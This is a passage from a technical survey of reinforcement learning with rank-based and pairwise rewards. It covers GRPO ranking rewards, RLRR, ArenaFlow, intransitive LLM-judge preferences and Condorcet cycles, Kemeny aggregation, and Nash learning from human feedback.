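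Like the average win rate, the average rank reward is always 1/2, so it can't show progress. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that comparisons move reward between outputs without changing the total, so they contribute nothing to the true gradient of the expected reward. They still change the policy under GRPO because it treats each reward as fixed, even though the update also changes the opponents. The paper shows that the part of GRPO's update that comes from comparisons is not the gradient of any objective. The policy can still improve if winning outputs really are better.

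Choi and colleagues ranked outputs by their scores, so they could plot progress using the raw scores on training and validation prompts, even though the updates used only the order. A judge that only compares outputs gives no scores, so researchers need anchors from outside the group to track progress. *RankBuffer* stores an ordered list of anchors for each prompt and updates it with new outputs during training, but its reward uses only the order within the current group.

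### Repairing the signal

#### Ties

The simplest remedy is to let outputs share a rank. Each tied output gets the average reward of the places the tied outputs occupy. If all eight tie, every advantage is zero. If one is excellent and the other seven tie, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, as with accurate scores. This depends on the judge declaring ties when it should, which pairwise judges rarely do. It also brings back the risk of outliers. If seven outputs tie and the judge wrongly places the eighth below them, that output gets −2.65.

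#### Skipping unstable groups

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops groups in which all rewards are equal. This filter never removes a strictly ranked group, because its outputs all get different rewards. A trainer could instead have the judge rank each group twice, with the outputs presented in a different order, and keep the group only if Kendall's τ between the two rankings is at least 0.5. Two random rankings of eight outputs reach that threshold only about 5% of the time, so it would remove most groups that the judge can't order.

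The second ranking doubles the amount of judging, and a judge that consistently favours long outputs would still pass the test. Averaging the two rankings is less effective than dropping the group, because when the rankings disagree, the averages lie close together and GRPO's division by the standard deviation spreads them out again.

#### Keeping margins

That division also limits the benefit of using vote shares. In the earlier example, A to D won 24, 17, 13 and 6 votes out of 30 each. Suppose another group of four stories won 17, 16, 14 and 13, differences that could easily be due to chance. GRPO would still give the best story in that group +1.26, compared with +1.38 in the first.

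Niu and colleagues note that some variants of GRPO leave out the division by the standard deviation. Each advantage is then the difference from the mean share, +0.30 for the best story in the first group and +0.07 for the best in the second, so weaker evidence produces a weaker update. Strict ranks don't gain this benefit, because their standard deviation is the same in every group.

#### Adding an absolute check

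Subtracting the same penalty from the reward of every output in a bad group has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. A check on absolute quality therefore has to affect outputs differently or be applied after the mean is subtracted.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* takes the first approach for agents that write software. It ranks attempts only against others with the same test result and adds a bounded extra reward based on the ranking. The paper also tried having the judge assess all attempts with the same test result together, which needed fewer calls but brought no clear improvement in preliminary experiments.

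Replacing the group mean with a fixed standard is riskier. When Niu and colleagues tried it on reasoning problems, both for GRPO and for their own method, performance dropped considerably and accuracy declined late in training.

### RLRR: ranks with a correctness check

Niu and colleagues' own method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, checks correctness at several points. The researchers trained a language model, the Ranking RM, to read four outputs together and return their order. A group of eight makes two sets of four. The procedure for a reasoning problem is as follows:

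1. The Ranking RM orders each set separately.
2. A program checks the answers and places all correct outputs above all incorrect ones.
3. Among the correct outputs, shorter ones come first, with lengths grouped into bands of 2,048 tokens. The Ranking RM's order decides only within a band.
4. A formula turns the final ranks into rewards, and GRPO computes the advantages.
5. The program limits any advantage that contradicts correctness. A correct output can't get less than −0.001, and an incorrect one can't get more than +0.001.

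The Ranking RM compares outputs only within the same set, so the best of four weak outputs gets the same initial rank as the best of four strong ones.

The researchers use two reward formulas. The pure version is the evenly spaced reward from 1 to 0. The hybrid version adds a small bonus to the correctness score, which is 1 or 0. Here the best rank is 1 and the worst is r_max:

reward = correctness + 0.1 · tanh(r_max / rank − 1)

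The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the bonus can't outweigh correctness. The researchers say this formula boosts the top-ranked outputs, but it barely separates them from each other. With eight ranks, the bonuses are 0.100, 0.100, 0.093, 0.076, 0.054, 0.032, 0.014 and 0.

The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks and two logic benchmarks for two starting models. DAPO was the strongest of the four baselines in three of the four columns.

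| Method | Maths, 1.5B | Logic, 1.5B | Maths, 8B | Logic, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 52.3 | 7.4 | 61.6 | 32.4 |
| GRPO | 53.4 | 12.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| DAPO | 54.0 | 17.6 | 64.2 | 63.3 |
| RLRR, hybrid | 55.4 | 24.8 | 65.9 | 64.8 |
| RLRR, pure | 55.5 | 18.8 | 64.1 | 61.9 |

The hybrid version also produced shorter outputs than GRPO, by 7% for the smaller model and 23% for the larger one.

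#### Where the gain comes from

Another experiment suggests that the Ranking RM's judgments explain only a small part of the improvement. Niu and colleagues kept correct outputs above incorrect ones but randomized the order within each set. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 36.3 with GRPO, 37.5 with the random order and 38.0 with the Ranking RM. The random order accounted for 1.2 points of the 1.7-point gain.

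If this version kept the limits on advantages, they could explain how a random order helps. When all eight outputs are correct, the pure reward gives the top four advantages of +1.53, +1.09, +0.65 and +0.22, while the limit reduces the penalties on the other four to almost nothing. The update then reinforces correct outputs whatever their order. When all eight are wrong, it discourages wrong outputs in the same way. The limits apply after GRPO subtracts the mean, so they provide the absolute standard that ranks lack.

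Group size had a similar effect. On average, RLRR led GRPO by 0.4 points with groups of 4 and by 1.0 with groups of 8, but both scored 55.4 with groups of 16. Larger groups are less often all correct or all wrong. If a policy solves a problem 90% of the time, all the outputs are correct in 43% of groups of 8 but only 19% of groups of 16. A smaller share of large groups therefore gives GRPO no training signal, so ranking has less to add.

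The correctness rule also mattered more than the length rule in the re-ranking. Removing the correctness rule lowered the average score on six benchmarks from 47.1 to 45.7, while removing the length rule left it almost unchanged at 47.2 and made outputs about 5% longer.

#### Writing without a correctness check

Open-ended writing is a better test of ranks alone. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with the scores of two existing scalar reward models, then again with only the order of those scores. Discarding the score gaps raised the WritingBench result from 72.88 to 73.64 with one reward model and from 73.12 to 74.71 with the other. Training with the Ranking RM gave a score of 81.33.

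Converting to ranks therefore added about 1 to 1.5 points, while switching to the Ranking RM added at least 6.6 more. Most of Pref-GRPO's gain on images also came with the change of judge. The new judge in the writing experiment read the outputs together but also had different training data, so reading them together may not be the main reason for its success.

### ArenaFlow: from the whole output to its steps

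All the methods so far give every token in an output the same advantage. An agent that plans a trip may make one decisive search and several pointless ones, and a good final rank reinforces them all equally. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) keeps ArenaRL's seeded knockout and rank rewards but uses the judge's explanations to give some steps more credit. In each match, the judge identifies the winner and the steps that contributed most to its victory.

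Steps that the judge names in later rounds count for more, because they helped to beat stronger opponents. If the tournament has D rounds, the weight of round m is

w_m = exp(ηm / D) / sum over all rounds j of exp(ηj / D)

where η sets how quickly the weights rise. A step's credit is the sum of the weights of the rounds in which the judge named it. Dividing by the highest credit of any step in the same output gives a number g between 0 and 1, and the step's advantage becomes

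A_step = A + max(A, 0) · g

Suppose η is 1 and an agent wins a group of 16, which takes four rounds. Its advantage is +1.63. If the judge named its hotel search in all four rounds and its budget check only in the final, the hotel search gets g = 1 and an advantage of +3.25. The budget check gets g = 0.35 and an advantage of +2.20. The remaining steps keep +1.63.

The max function leaves outputs with negative advantages unchanged, so the method singles out good steps but not the mistakes that lost a match. Dividing each output's credits by its own highest credit also reduces the effect of the round weights. If an output won only its first match, its named steps all get g = 1, the same as the champion's best step.

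ArenaFlow also builds a library of strategies from winning outputs and inserts up to three of them into the agent's prompt for later tasks. On the Open-Travel benchmark, this table separates the two additions:

| Version | Mean win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| ArenaRL | 35.9 |
| ArenaFlow without the strategy library | 41.2 |
| ArenaFlow without step credit | 48.6 |
| Full ArenaFlow | 55.4 |

Step credit added 6.8 points when the library was present, and the library added 14.2 points when step credit was present, so most of the improvement over ArenaRL doesn't come from finer advantages. The ArenaRL baseline also started without fine-tuning on examples. The original ArenaRL paper reported 41.8% for a model that was fine-tuned first, which is slightly better than ArenaFlow without its library.

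Qwen3-Max, the judge that assigned credit, was again one of the two evaluators. But ArenaFlow scored 56.8% when GPT-5 was the training judge, so the result doesn't depend on using the same model in both roles.

To test whether the judge picks the right steps, Zhang and colleagues had three people label the decisive steps in 200 comparisons. The human majority agreed with 82% of the steps the judge named, and the judge found 77% of the steps people had marked. About one in six of the judge's steps therefore got extra credit that the annotators would not have given. Training took 8% longer than with ArenaRL and used 30% more tokens.

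## What a consistent ranking assumes and how judges violate it

A knockout tournament always produces a champion, and counting wins always gives every output a score, even when the judge's verdicts are inconsistent. Verdicts are *transitive* if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. A judge that compares stories two at a time may instead prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These verdicts form a *cycle*, and no ranking of the stories agrees with all three.

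### Assumptions from weak to strong

Write p_AB for the probability that the judge picks A when it compares A with B. The weakest useful assumption is that the judge treats the pair the same way on every repetition and in either order of presentation. In the strictest form it always gives the same verdict, so p_AB is 0 or 1. In a looser form the judge may waver, but only at a fixed rate. The other assumptions concern three outputs. The table shows what each implies if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time:

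| Assumption | Condition | How often A must beat C |
|---|---|---|
| Stable verdicts | p_AB is the same on repetition and in either order | No restriction |
| Transitive majorities | If p_AB and p_BC exceed 1/2, so does p_AC | More than 50% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | If p_AB and p_BC are at least 1/2, p_AC is at least as large as the larger of them | At least 70% |
| Bradley–Terry | The odds multiply: 7/3 × 6/4 = 3.5 | 78% |

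Each assumption except the strict form of stability includes those above it. Strong stochastic transitivity covers far more than Bradley–Terry. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) explain in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that it holds whenever each output has a hidden score, the judge adds independent noise of the same kind to both scores, and the higher total wins. A judge that violates it therefore doesn't follow any single noisy ranking of this type.

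A wavering judge can produce cycles even if its majorities are perfectly transitive. In the earlier example of four stories, A beat B 7–3, B beat C 6–4 and A beat C 8–2, which is very close to a Bradley–Terry pattern. If the judge voted only once on each pair with these probabilities, the three verdicts would form a cycle with probability

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.18

Three coin flips would do so 25% of the time.

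### What each reward needs

Any table of votes yields win rates, whether or not the verdicts are transitive, but the output that wins a direct comparison may not get a higher reward than the output it beat.

Rewards that use only majority verdicts need only transitive majorities. If X beats Y and Y beats the anchor, then X beats the anchor, so X never gets a lower reward than Y. Counting each output's majority wins also reproduces the order. In a knockout, transitivity guarantees that the best output wins, although the lower places still depend on the draw.

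Ranking outputs by win rate assumes strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B, then A must do at least as well as B against every other output, so A's win rate can't be lower than B's. Without this assumption, B can have the higher win rate even though A beats it. In the earlier example, A beat every rival 6–4, but B had the higher win rate because it beat C and D 9–1. Strong stochastic transitivity would have required A to beat C and D by at least 9–1. Rewards based on the probability that the judge prefers an output to a single reference rely on the same assumption.

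A Bradley–Terry fit relies on the full Bradley–Terry assumption only when some pairs are missing. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the judge has compared every pair equally often, the fit ranks outputs by their win rates even if the assumption is false. They also note that if the majority verdict on each pair is taken before fitting, the fit instead ranks outputs by how many others they beat by majority.

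### Where cycles come from

Some cycles are accidents of wavering. Others persist however often the judge votes, and they have two main sources.

One source is a judge that weighs several criteria differently from pair to pair. Suppose it goes by plot, unless two plots are within a point of each other, in which case it goes by style:

| Story | Plot | Style |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 7 |
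| C | 7 | 5 |

A judge might prefer story A to B and B to C for their style, but C to A for its plot. Each verdict is reasonable on its own, but together they form a cycle. A fixed weighting of plot and style would prevent the cycle by giving each story a single total score.

Majority votes can also produce cycles when every judge is consistent. Suppose three readers rank three stories from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the 18th century, and theorists call such a set of majorities a *Condorcet cycle*.

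Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model can behave like a group of readers because it learned from texts by millions of people with incompatible values, and each answer may follow a different one of several consistent orderings. To test this, they asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of items from four sets of 50: jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They varied the wording of the prompt and showed every pair in both orders. In one dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

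Violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than a single noisy ranking could explain, and this remained true for every model and task when the researchers held the prompt and the order of presentation fixed. They then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry rankings to the votes and calculated the effective number of rankings in it. On jokes, the set closest to creative writing, that number was one for Gemma 3 12B and about three for Gemma 4 31B. On the moral dilemmas, it was one for Gemma 4 31B.

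The mixture describes the votes, but this doesn't prove that the models contain several sets of values. Describing some models' votes on city populations also took several rankings, even though those questions have one correct answer, so differences in taste can't be the whole explanation. A model can also violate strong stochastic transitivity without its preferences forming a cycle. If it prefers A to C 65% of the time instead of the required 70%, its majority preferences are still transitive.

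### When no reward can represent the preferences

A ranking method might seem able to avoid the problem by choosing a better formula for the reward. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, show that none exists when the majorities form a cycle. They say that a reward function r captures a set of preferences if

P(y beats y′) > 1/2 implies r(y) > r(y′)

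A reward function captures the preferences if it puts the outputs in the right order. It doesn't need meaningful gaps between scores or a Bradley–Terry link between scores and probabilities. For any finite set of three or more outputs with no tied pairs, such a function provably exists if and only if the set contains no Condorcet cycle.

A reward can agree with every pairwise comparison exactly when the comparisons contain no cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the reward would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. If there is no cycle, some output must be unbeaten. We can give it the highest reward, remove it, and repeat with the rest, using a lower reward each time.

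Checking for cycles among untied outputs only requires checking groups of three, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D do. The same step shortens any longer cycle. The argument depends on there being no ties, because if A tied with C and B tied with D, the cycle of four would contain no cycle of three.

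When Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three outputs at random, about 6% of the resulting populations had a cycle. They also prove that when at least three people rank the outputs independently, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of outputs grows. The proof covers rankings chosen uniformly at random and a model in which better outputs tend to rank higher and differences in quality stay within fixed limits.

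The second result is more realistic, but a policy samples only 8 or 16 outputs per group, and a limiting result is a poor guide to groups that small. Three people who ranked 8 outputs completely at random would produce about 3 cyclic triples out of 56 on average, and people who largely agree would produce fewer. A group without a cycle can be ranked consistently, even if cycles exist elsewhere among the policy's possible outputs. If a group contains a cycle, any reward that gives each output a single fixed score must contradict at least one majority preference. Methods that seek a game-theoretic equilibrium avoid this by not assigning such scores.

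### One cycle, several rewards

Suppose the judge votes ten times on each pair of four new stories (invented numbers):

| Story | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 7 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| B | 3 | – | 8 | 8 | 19 |
| C | 6 | 2 | – | 7 | 15 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 6 |

Story A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. D loses to all of them. A, B and C tie on majority wins (the Copeland score), with two each. Win rates (the Borda score) rank the stories A, B, C, D, at 0.67, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.20.

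The *Kemeny rule*, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, considers every possible order and picks the one that overrules the fewest votes. An order that puts A above B overrules the three votes for B, for example. D comes last in the best order, so only the other three matter:

| Order | Overruled votes among A, B and C |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 + 2 + 6 = 11 |
| B, C, A | 2 + 4 + 7 = 13 |
| C, A, B | 4 + 3 + 8 = 15 |

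The three remaining orders contradict 15, 17 and 19 votes. The rule breaks a cycle of three at the narrowest majority, which here is C's 6–4 win over A.

These choices affect the update. GRPO would compute the following advantages, with evenly spaced ranks for the Kemeny order:

| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority wins | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Win rate | +0.91 | +0.72 | 0 | −1.63 |
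| Kemeny ranks | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

Depending on the method, the same 60 votes make C more probable, make it less probable or leave its probability unchanged. All three methods agree about D, so the cycle affects only part of the signal.

A knockout hides the cycle. It produces a champion, but the champion is whichever of A, B and C meets D in the first round. If A meets D, B beats C and then loses the final to A. If B meets D, C beats A and then loses to B. If C meets D, A beats B and then loses to C. ArenaRL's seeding would pair the top seed with the bottom seed, so if D were seeded last, the preliminary scores alone would decide the champion. Comparing every story with a single anchor is just as arbitrary. Only C beats A, only A beats B, and only B beats C, so the choice of anchor determines which story comes first.

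Fitting Bradley–Terry scores gives about 0.57 for A, 0.46 for B, 0.02 for C and −1.05 for D. The fit therefore predicts that A beats C 64% of the time, although A won only four of their ten votes. The scores look as reasonable as those from a consistent table, so a trainer who inspects only the scores won't notice the cycle.

Adding a near-copy of one output can also reverse the win-rate order of two others. Suppose the policy samples a near-copy of C, which gets the same votes against the others as C does and ties with C itself. A's win rate falls to 0.60 and B's rises to 0.68, so B overtakes A although neither story has changed. The Kemeny rule would no longer separate A, B, C from B, C, A, since each order would overrule 19 votes, not counting those between the two versions of C. Halpern and colleagues raise this concern about reward models, because language models often produce many paraphrases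 of the same answer. Under strong stochastic transitivity, near-copies couldn't reverse the order of A and B, because the better output would do at least as well against every opponent.

### How often judges contradict themselves

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured cycles on AlpacaEval. They compared the answers of three models to the same instruction, showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged its preferences. The table gives the percentage of instructions with a cycle:

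| Models that wrote the answers | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| All clearly different in strength | 3.98 | 21.37 |
| The two weaker ones similar | 5.96 | 22.48 |
| The two stronger ones similar | 3.98 | 22.86 |
| All similar | 8.45 | 20.87 |

With the stronger judge, cycles were about twice as common when all three models were similar as when all three differed clearly. The weaker judge's cycle rate was close to the 25% expected from coin flips in every case. Outputs in a training group come from a single policy, so the last row is probably the closest match. At a rate of 8.45%, a group of 8 outputs would contain about five cyclic triples.

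Much of the inconsistency came from the order of presentation. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, reversing the order changed at least one of the three verdicts for more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was much more stable, and its cycles were more common where its verdicts depended on order. But some cycles occurred even when reversing the order changed none of the three verdicts, so position bias doesn't explain all of them.

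Both of these judges are old, and newer measurements don't show a steady decline in transitivity violations. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports that 4.7% of GPT-4o's judgments violated transitivity, compared with 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Its test leaves out triples that can't reveal a violation, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, but they suggest that a newer judge isn't necessarily more consistent.

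Many groups can also contain a cycle even when the average share of cyclic triples is low. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, and eight is also the group size in many training runs. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, but a third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge. For fluency, the share of documents with a cycle reached two thirds with Llama-3.1-70B. The summaries were all quite fluent, so the judge had little basis for ranking them.

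The worst document with Mistral-Small had cycles in 30.4% of its triples, or 17 out of 56. A formula that Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) use in *Can LLMs Rank?* puts this in perspective. If output i wins w_i comparisons and no pair is tied, then

cyclic triples = N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 − sum of w_i(w_i − 1)/2

The formula works because every triple without a cycle has exactly one output that beats the other two, so the sum counts the triples without a cycle. For the four stories, the formula gives 4 − 3 = 1 cyclic triple. Eight outputs can have at most 20 cyclic triples, so 17 is close to the maximum. A trainer who already compares all pairs can compute this number from the win counts without another call to the judge.

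Larger groups are more likely to contain a cycle. If the outputs come from the same policy, the chance that any three form a cycle doesn't depend on group size, but 16 outputs form 560 triples, ten times as many as 8 outputs do.

Xu and colleagues found no cycles between models once they averaged the judge's preferences over all instructions, but the ranking still depended on which model was the fixed opponent. They ranked 20 models by win rate against each model in turn, and on average two of these rankings put only 61% of the models in the same position. Small differences between similar models could explain many of these changes. GRPO can't rely on averaging over instructions within a group, because it computes rewards separately for each prompt.

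### Repairs

#### More votes and more judges

Repeated voting works well against cycles caused by random variation in the judge's votes. In the consistent example where A beat B 7–3, B beat C 6–4 and A beat C 8–2, single votes formed a cycle 18% of the time. Taking the majority of 11 votes on each pair would cut this to about 3%.

Voting has the opposite effect on a Condorcet cycle. Suppose that for each vote the judge adopts the view of one of the three readers at random. It then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. Single votes form a cycle 33% of the time, and majorities of 11 votes do so 68% of the time, because more votes reveal the judge's majority preferences more accurately and those preferences are cyclic. A trainer can therefore test a cycle by adding votes. If it persists, it probably isn't noise.

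Judging each pair in both orders, rather than in one random order, also reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44% on instructions where its verdicts depended on order, but it didn't help GPT-3.5-Turbo. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict reduced position bias but led to more cycles, which matters for training because many judges used there reason first.

Adding judges provides less information than one might expect, because different judges often make the same mistakes. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgments of advertising in chatbot answers, compared a majority vote of eight untrained judges with a single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences. The panel scored lower on both reported measures of agreement with people, 47.87 against 50.54 and 50.43 against 55.76. Instead of giving judges equal votes, *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimates how reliable each judge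 is and weights its comparisons accordingly. Even if each judge is consistent, a panel can still produce a Condorcet cycle.

#### Kemeny aggregation

The Kemeny rule has a good justification if one true order exists and each vote is independently correct with the same probability q, which is above one half. The probability of the observed votes is then proportional to

q^(votes the order respects) × (1 − q)^(votes it overrules)

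The order that contradicts the fewest votes makes the observed votes most probable. If q is 0.7, the votes on the four stories are (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4 times as probable under A, B, C, D as under B, C, A, D. The rule returns a strict order without showing how close the alternatives were.

Computing the best order is practical for groups of this size. Sixteen outputs have about 21 trillion possible orders, but a program can find the best one by working through their 65,536 subsets. Wang and colleagues use a faster approximation that accepts the clearest majorities first and discards later ones that would close a cycle. On the four stories, it accepts B over C and A over B before it reaches C over A, so it also arrives at A, B, C, D.

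When they trained without the repair, AlpacaEval scores fell by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and by 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. Scores on MMLU-Redux, a knowledge test, fell by 1.3 and 1.5 points. It is encouraging that all four scores fell, but differences this small could vary between runs. With the larger judge, adding both the repair and eight-vote majorities had raised the AlpacaEval score by only 1.3 points, less than the 1.9-point apparent effect of the repair alone.

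Gupta and Kumar measured accuracy instead of training results and found no benefit from repairing cycles. They used a version of the Kemeny rule that reverses as few majority verdicts as possible, and compared its ranking with human ratings. Relative to win rates, agreement (Kendall's τ) was higher for one judge, lower for another and unchanged for two. Both differences were 0.071, the effect of swapping one pair in a ranking of eight. They conclude that the cycles are scattered noise. The test is too coarse to establish that, since one swapped pair is little evidence of whether the repair improves the order of outputs within a training group. Chawla and colleagues collected many votes on each pair and found systematic violations, though on different tasks.

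#### Ties

Treating close results as ties avoids rewarding differences that the votes don't support. If the trainer counts results as close as 6–4 as ties, C no longer beats A, and the cycle disappears. With half a win for a tie, the stories get 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 0 wins. This gives the same order as the Kemeny rule, but the advantages (+1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60) are closer to those from win rates. However, the designer has to choose the threshold, and with only ten votes, chance can strongly affect the results.

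Another option is to give all members of a cycle the same rank, as counting majority wins does for A, B and C. This loses information if the cycle came from noise. If the cycle reflects a real conflict between tastes, tying them is probably the fairest choice, since the three readers in Condorcet's example give no reason to reward one story above the others.

Letting the judge declare ties itself is less promising. When Xu and colleagues tried it, both position bias and cycles increased.

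### A consistent order can still be wrong

Every repair here uses the judge's own votes, so it can't correct an error that those votes share. If a judge always prefers the longer output, its verdicts are transitive and the Kemeny rule has nothing to change. Pokharel and colleagues note that their measure also can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent.

Agreement between repeated rankings does not guarantee consistency either. In tests on ranking homeless households and emergency patients by need, Qwen2.5-7B gave the most similar rankings from one run to the next of the three judges on all four datasets, but it also had the most cycles on three of them. A process can produce stable rankings from contradictory judgments if it resolves the contradictions the same way each time. SERL's reward for consistent judgments has the same limit.

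A repair can discard a correct verdict and keep a mistaken one. Suppose the four outputs are attempts at an open research problem instead of stories, and the true order is C, A, B, D. The judge correctly prefers C to A and A to B. Its only mistake is to prefer B to C, by 8–2, because B sounds more confident. The Kemeny rule gives more weight to wider margins, so it keeps this mistaken verdict and overrules the correct verdict that C beats A, which had a narrower margin. It returns A, B, C, D, and training on those ranks makes C, the best attempt, less probable.

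## Training on preferences that form no single ranking

If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in most comparisons, any reward that gives each output a fixed score contradicts at least one of those preferences. But a policy is a probability distribution over outputs, so it can produce A in some samples and B or C in others. Game theory provides a way to choose the proportions.

### The preference game

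Imagine two players who each submit a policy. Both policies answer the same prompt, and the judge picks the better output. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that the judge prefers an output from π to one from π′. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for the policy

π* = arg max over π of ( min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) )

The minimum is π's result against the opponent that beats it most often, and π* is the policy for which this worst result is highest. The worst result can't exceed 1/2, because any policy wins half its comparisons with a copy of itself. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that π* reaches 1/2, so no other policy beats π* more than half the time. If both players choose π*, neither can gain by switching, which makes the pair a *Nash equilibrium*. Voting theorists have studied the same solution since the 1960s under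 the name *maximal lottery*.

For a cycle of three outputs, we can find the equilibrium by hand. Let a be the amount by which A's chance of beating B exceeds 1/2, b the same for B against C, and c for C against A. A policy that writes the outputs with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C ties with an opponent that always writes A if

p_C · c = p_B · a

because C's advantage over A then cancels B's disadvantage. Opponents that always write B or always write C give two similar conditions, and all three hold when

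p_A : p_B : p_C = b : c : a

Each output's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. If the margins are equal, the policy produces each output a third of the time. Mixing outputs doesn't help an opponent, because its result is then an average of results that are all 1/2.

Three of the four stories form a cycle in which A beat B 7–3, B beat C 8–2, and C beat A 6–4. D lost to all three. The winners' win rates in the cycle exceed one half by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so at equilibrium the model writes A half the time, C a third of the time, B a sixth of the time, and never D. It writes C twice as often as B, despite C's lower win rate, because C is the only story that beats A.

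A story's weight can fall when the story does better in the comparisons. If A's win over B grew to 9–1, B would become a worse choice, which would help C, the story that B beats. A's weight would fall to 3/8, while B's would become 1/8 and C's 1/2. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, list this failure of *monotonicity* as a general property of maximal lotteries.

The equilibrium handles exact copies better than win rates do. If the policy could also write a copy of C that gets the same votes, C and its copy would split C's weight, and the weights of A and B would stay the same. Halpern and colleagues point out that approximate copies can still change the weights, however close they are to the original.

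### Win-rate rewards as self-play

A language model has far too many possible outputs for such a calculation, so researchers approach the equilibrium by training. The obvious method trains two policies against each other, which takes twice the memory and is often unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that one policy is enough. The game is symmetric, so two players that start out identical and follow the same update rule stay identical. A single policy can therefore play against itself. Its reward r_t(y) is the quantity that a win rate within a group estimates, the probability that y beats another sample from the current policy π_t. In its idealised form, the update is

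π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · r_t(y))

where η sets the step size. With η = 1, an output that wins 80% of its comparisons gains a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8, over one that wins 20%.

Scoring outputs by their wins against the policy's other samples is therefore one approximate step of self-play. This reward can work with cyclic preferences because it changes with the policy. When A is common, C gets a high reward for beating A, and when C is common, B gets a high reward for beating C.

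Unlike the idealised update, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. At an equilibrium, every output that the policy still produces has an expected win rate of 1/2, so differences in win rate within a group depend only on which outputs the policy sampled. Dividing by the standard deviation would amplify these differences.

Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on small choice problems and simulated robots, not language models. In their practical version, the policy makes an attempt, a preference function compares it with 10 to 100 recent attempts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains on the average result. On three options with cyclic preferences, self-play came very close to the equilibrium. Training on a learned reward model produced a policy that nearly always chose the same option.

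When the researchers reversed some of the preferences at random, self-play matched the reward model on some tasks but did noticeably worse on others. This is probably because fitting a reward model averages out errors across many comparisons.

### Does self-play settle down?

In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a plane, and each final position lost to positions slightly further around a circle. The policy never settled, and the robot's final position kept moving around the circle during training. Averaged over training, however, the positions were spread around the circle as the equilibrium requires.

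A short calculation shows why. Suppose the equilibrium π* gives some weight to every output, as it does for a cycle of three. It then wins exactly half its comparisons against any policy. One exact self-play update changes the KL divergence between π* and the current policy by

log( sum over y of π_t(y) · exp(η · r_t(y)) ) − η/2

The average of r_t over the policy's own samples is 1/2, and an average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so the change can't be negative. Each step moves the policy further from the equilibrium unless all the outputs have the same win rate, in which case the distance stays the same.

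Averaging solves this in theory. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from T steps approaches the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√T, or roughly as 1/T if one option clearly beats all the others. Using the average means picking one of the past policies at random for each output, so a developer would have to store them all, which takes a lot of space for large language models.

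Munos and colleagues avoid averaging by penalising both players for moving away from the starting policy μ. In the theoretical version of their algorithm, Nash-MD, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of this penalised game. After T updates, its KL divergence from that equilibrium is at most

8 / (τ² · (T + 1))

where τ is the strength of the penalty. For a divergence of 0.1, the bound requires about 8,000 updates if τ is 0.1 and about 800,000 if τ is 0.01. A strong penalty gives faster convergence, but to a policy closer to the starting point. The proof also assumes that the policy stores a separate probability for every output, whereas a neural network's parameters affect many outputs at once.

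*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the latest policy converges under more realistic assumptions about its parameters. It also identifies a possible source of instability in simple self-play and adds a stabilising step to address it. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that most convergence proofs assume a fixed and known preference game. In practice, however, trainers learn about the preferences only through the outputs they compare.

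### Nash learning from human feedback

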